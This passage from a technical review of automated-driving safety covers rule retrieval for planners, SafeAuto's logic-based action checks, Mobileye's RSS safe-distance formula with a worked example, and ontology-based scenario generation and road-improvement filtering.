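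The percentages in the last column exaggerate the problem. If only one rule applies in a scene, a search that returns 16 rules can't score above 6%, and if the reasoner finds no risk, every retrieved rule counts as wrong. The reasoner scores 100% by definition, because its output is the standard. Xia and colleagues counted only 8% of KnowVal's retrieved passages as irrelevant, but they treated general rules, such as speed limits, as suitable for any scene. A passage could therefore count as suitable without identifying a particular danger in the scene.

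Retrieved rules also helped somewhat, even though most didn't apply. The better KnowVal-style search raised the overall planning score by 1.3 points over using no rules, and the reasoner's conclusions added about as much again. These results support checking a rule's conditions before giving the rule to the model, but the test used only recorded scenes. Each warning from Liu and colleagues' method follows from the detected facts and the rules, but the model that receives it can still fail to act on it.

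### Checking the planner's output

Checking an action after the planner has chosen it can give a firmer guarantee, because software can block the action before it reaches the brakes or steering. *SafeAuto* presents such a check for a language model that also processes images. It translates traffic rules such as "red light means stop" into logic and uses them in a Markov logic network to check the model's proposed action against what the perception software has recognised. Because the network's rules aren't strict, engineers would need a separate strict rule or a threshold to exclude an action completely.

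Commercial safety checks can be simpler and don't need an ontology. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. They require a car to keep a safe distance, avoid cutting in recklessly, and be careful where visibility is poor. They also require it to avoid a crash if it can do so safely, even when it has priority. The minimum distance behind another car is

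d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a while it reacts and then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B. If both cars are driving at 50 kilometres an hour, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum is about 34 metres. If a learned planner proposes a path that would reduce the gap below this, the safety layer can reject it or brake.

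As long as its assumptions hold, this rule can guarantee that the car won't hit the one in front, no matter how the planner chose the path. The guarantee no longer applies if the car in front brakes at 9 metres per second squared, or if perception overestimates the gap by 5 metres. Collision rules also don't cover all of traffic law. Waymo's cars could have passed a stopped school bus without coming too close to anyone, so a distance check alone wouldn't have prevented those violations.

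Hand-written rules also improved the Diffusion Planner's scores in the nuPlan tests. But those simulations supplied perfect object lists, so they didn't test how well the rules work when the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Using knowledge before the car drives

Reasoning time hardly matters when engineers use the ontology before the car is on the road. In *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022) use one to create rare scenes for training and testing. Germany requires makers of highly automated cars to demonstrate their safety with a catalogue of test scenarios, but rare events are hard to collect on real roads.

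The ontology has 100 classes, covering road users, actions, weather, and the conditions that trigger an event. For the right turn in Nagoya, a designer could define an oncoming truck and a motorcycle hidden behind it, and make the motorcycle pull out when the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the intersection. One program creates the individuals and links, and another converts them to OpenSCENARIO, a format the CARLA simulator can run. The designer can then add fog or replace the motorcycle with a bicycle. Because each scenario is also an ontology, engineers can search the collection for, say, every scene with a hidden vehicle in the rain.

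The ontology also classifies what makes a scene unusual. The problem may be in the camera, such as a dead pixel, or in the scene, such as a picture of people on a billboard. It may also develop over time, such as when someone breaks a traffic rule. Bogdoll and colleagues also examined earlier ontologies and found that the Nagoya group's could describe complex scenes with vehicles but lacked the detail for complex scenarios.

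A person still has to think of each situation, or at least of the elements to combine. Bogdoll and colleagues hope that training on such scenes will make neural networks more robust, but running a scene in a simulator doesn't test this. The ontology gives the scenarios a consistent structure, but once a network has trained on them, no rule from the ontology constrains what it does on the road.

*OD-RASE* (Shimomura, Nambata and colleagues, 2025) addresses road layouts that cause accidents, which road authorities typically improve only after an accident has happened. A vision-language model proposes improvements, and software filters them using an ontology based on expert knowledge of road traffic. The paper also presents a model that produces proposals with pictures of the improved road. The output is infrastructure advice for the people who build roads and doesn't directly control a car.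 The filter can remove unsuitable proposals but can't add one for a hazard that the vision-language model has overlooked.
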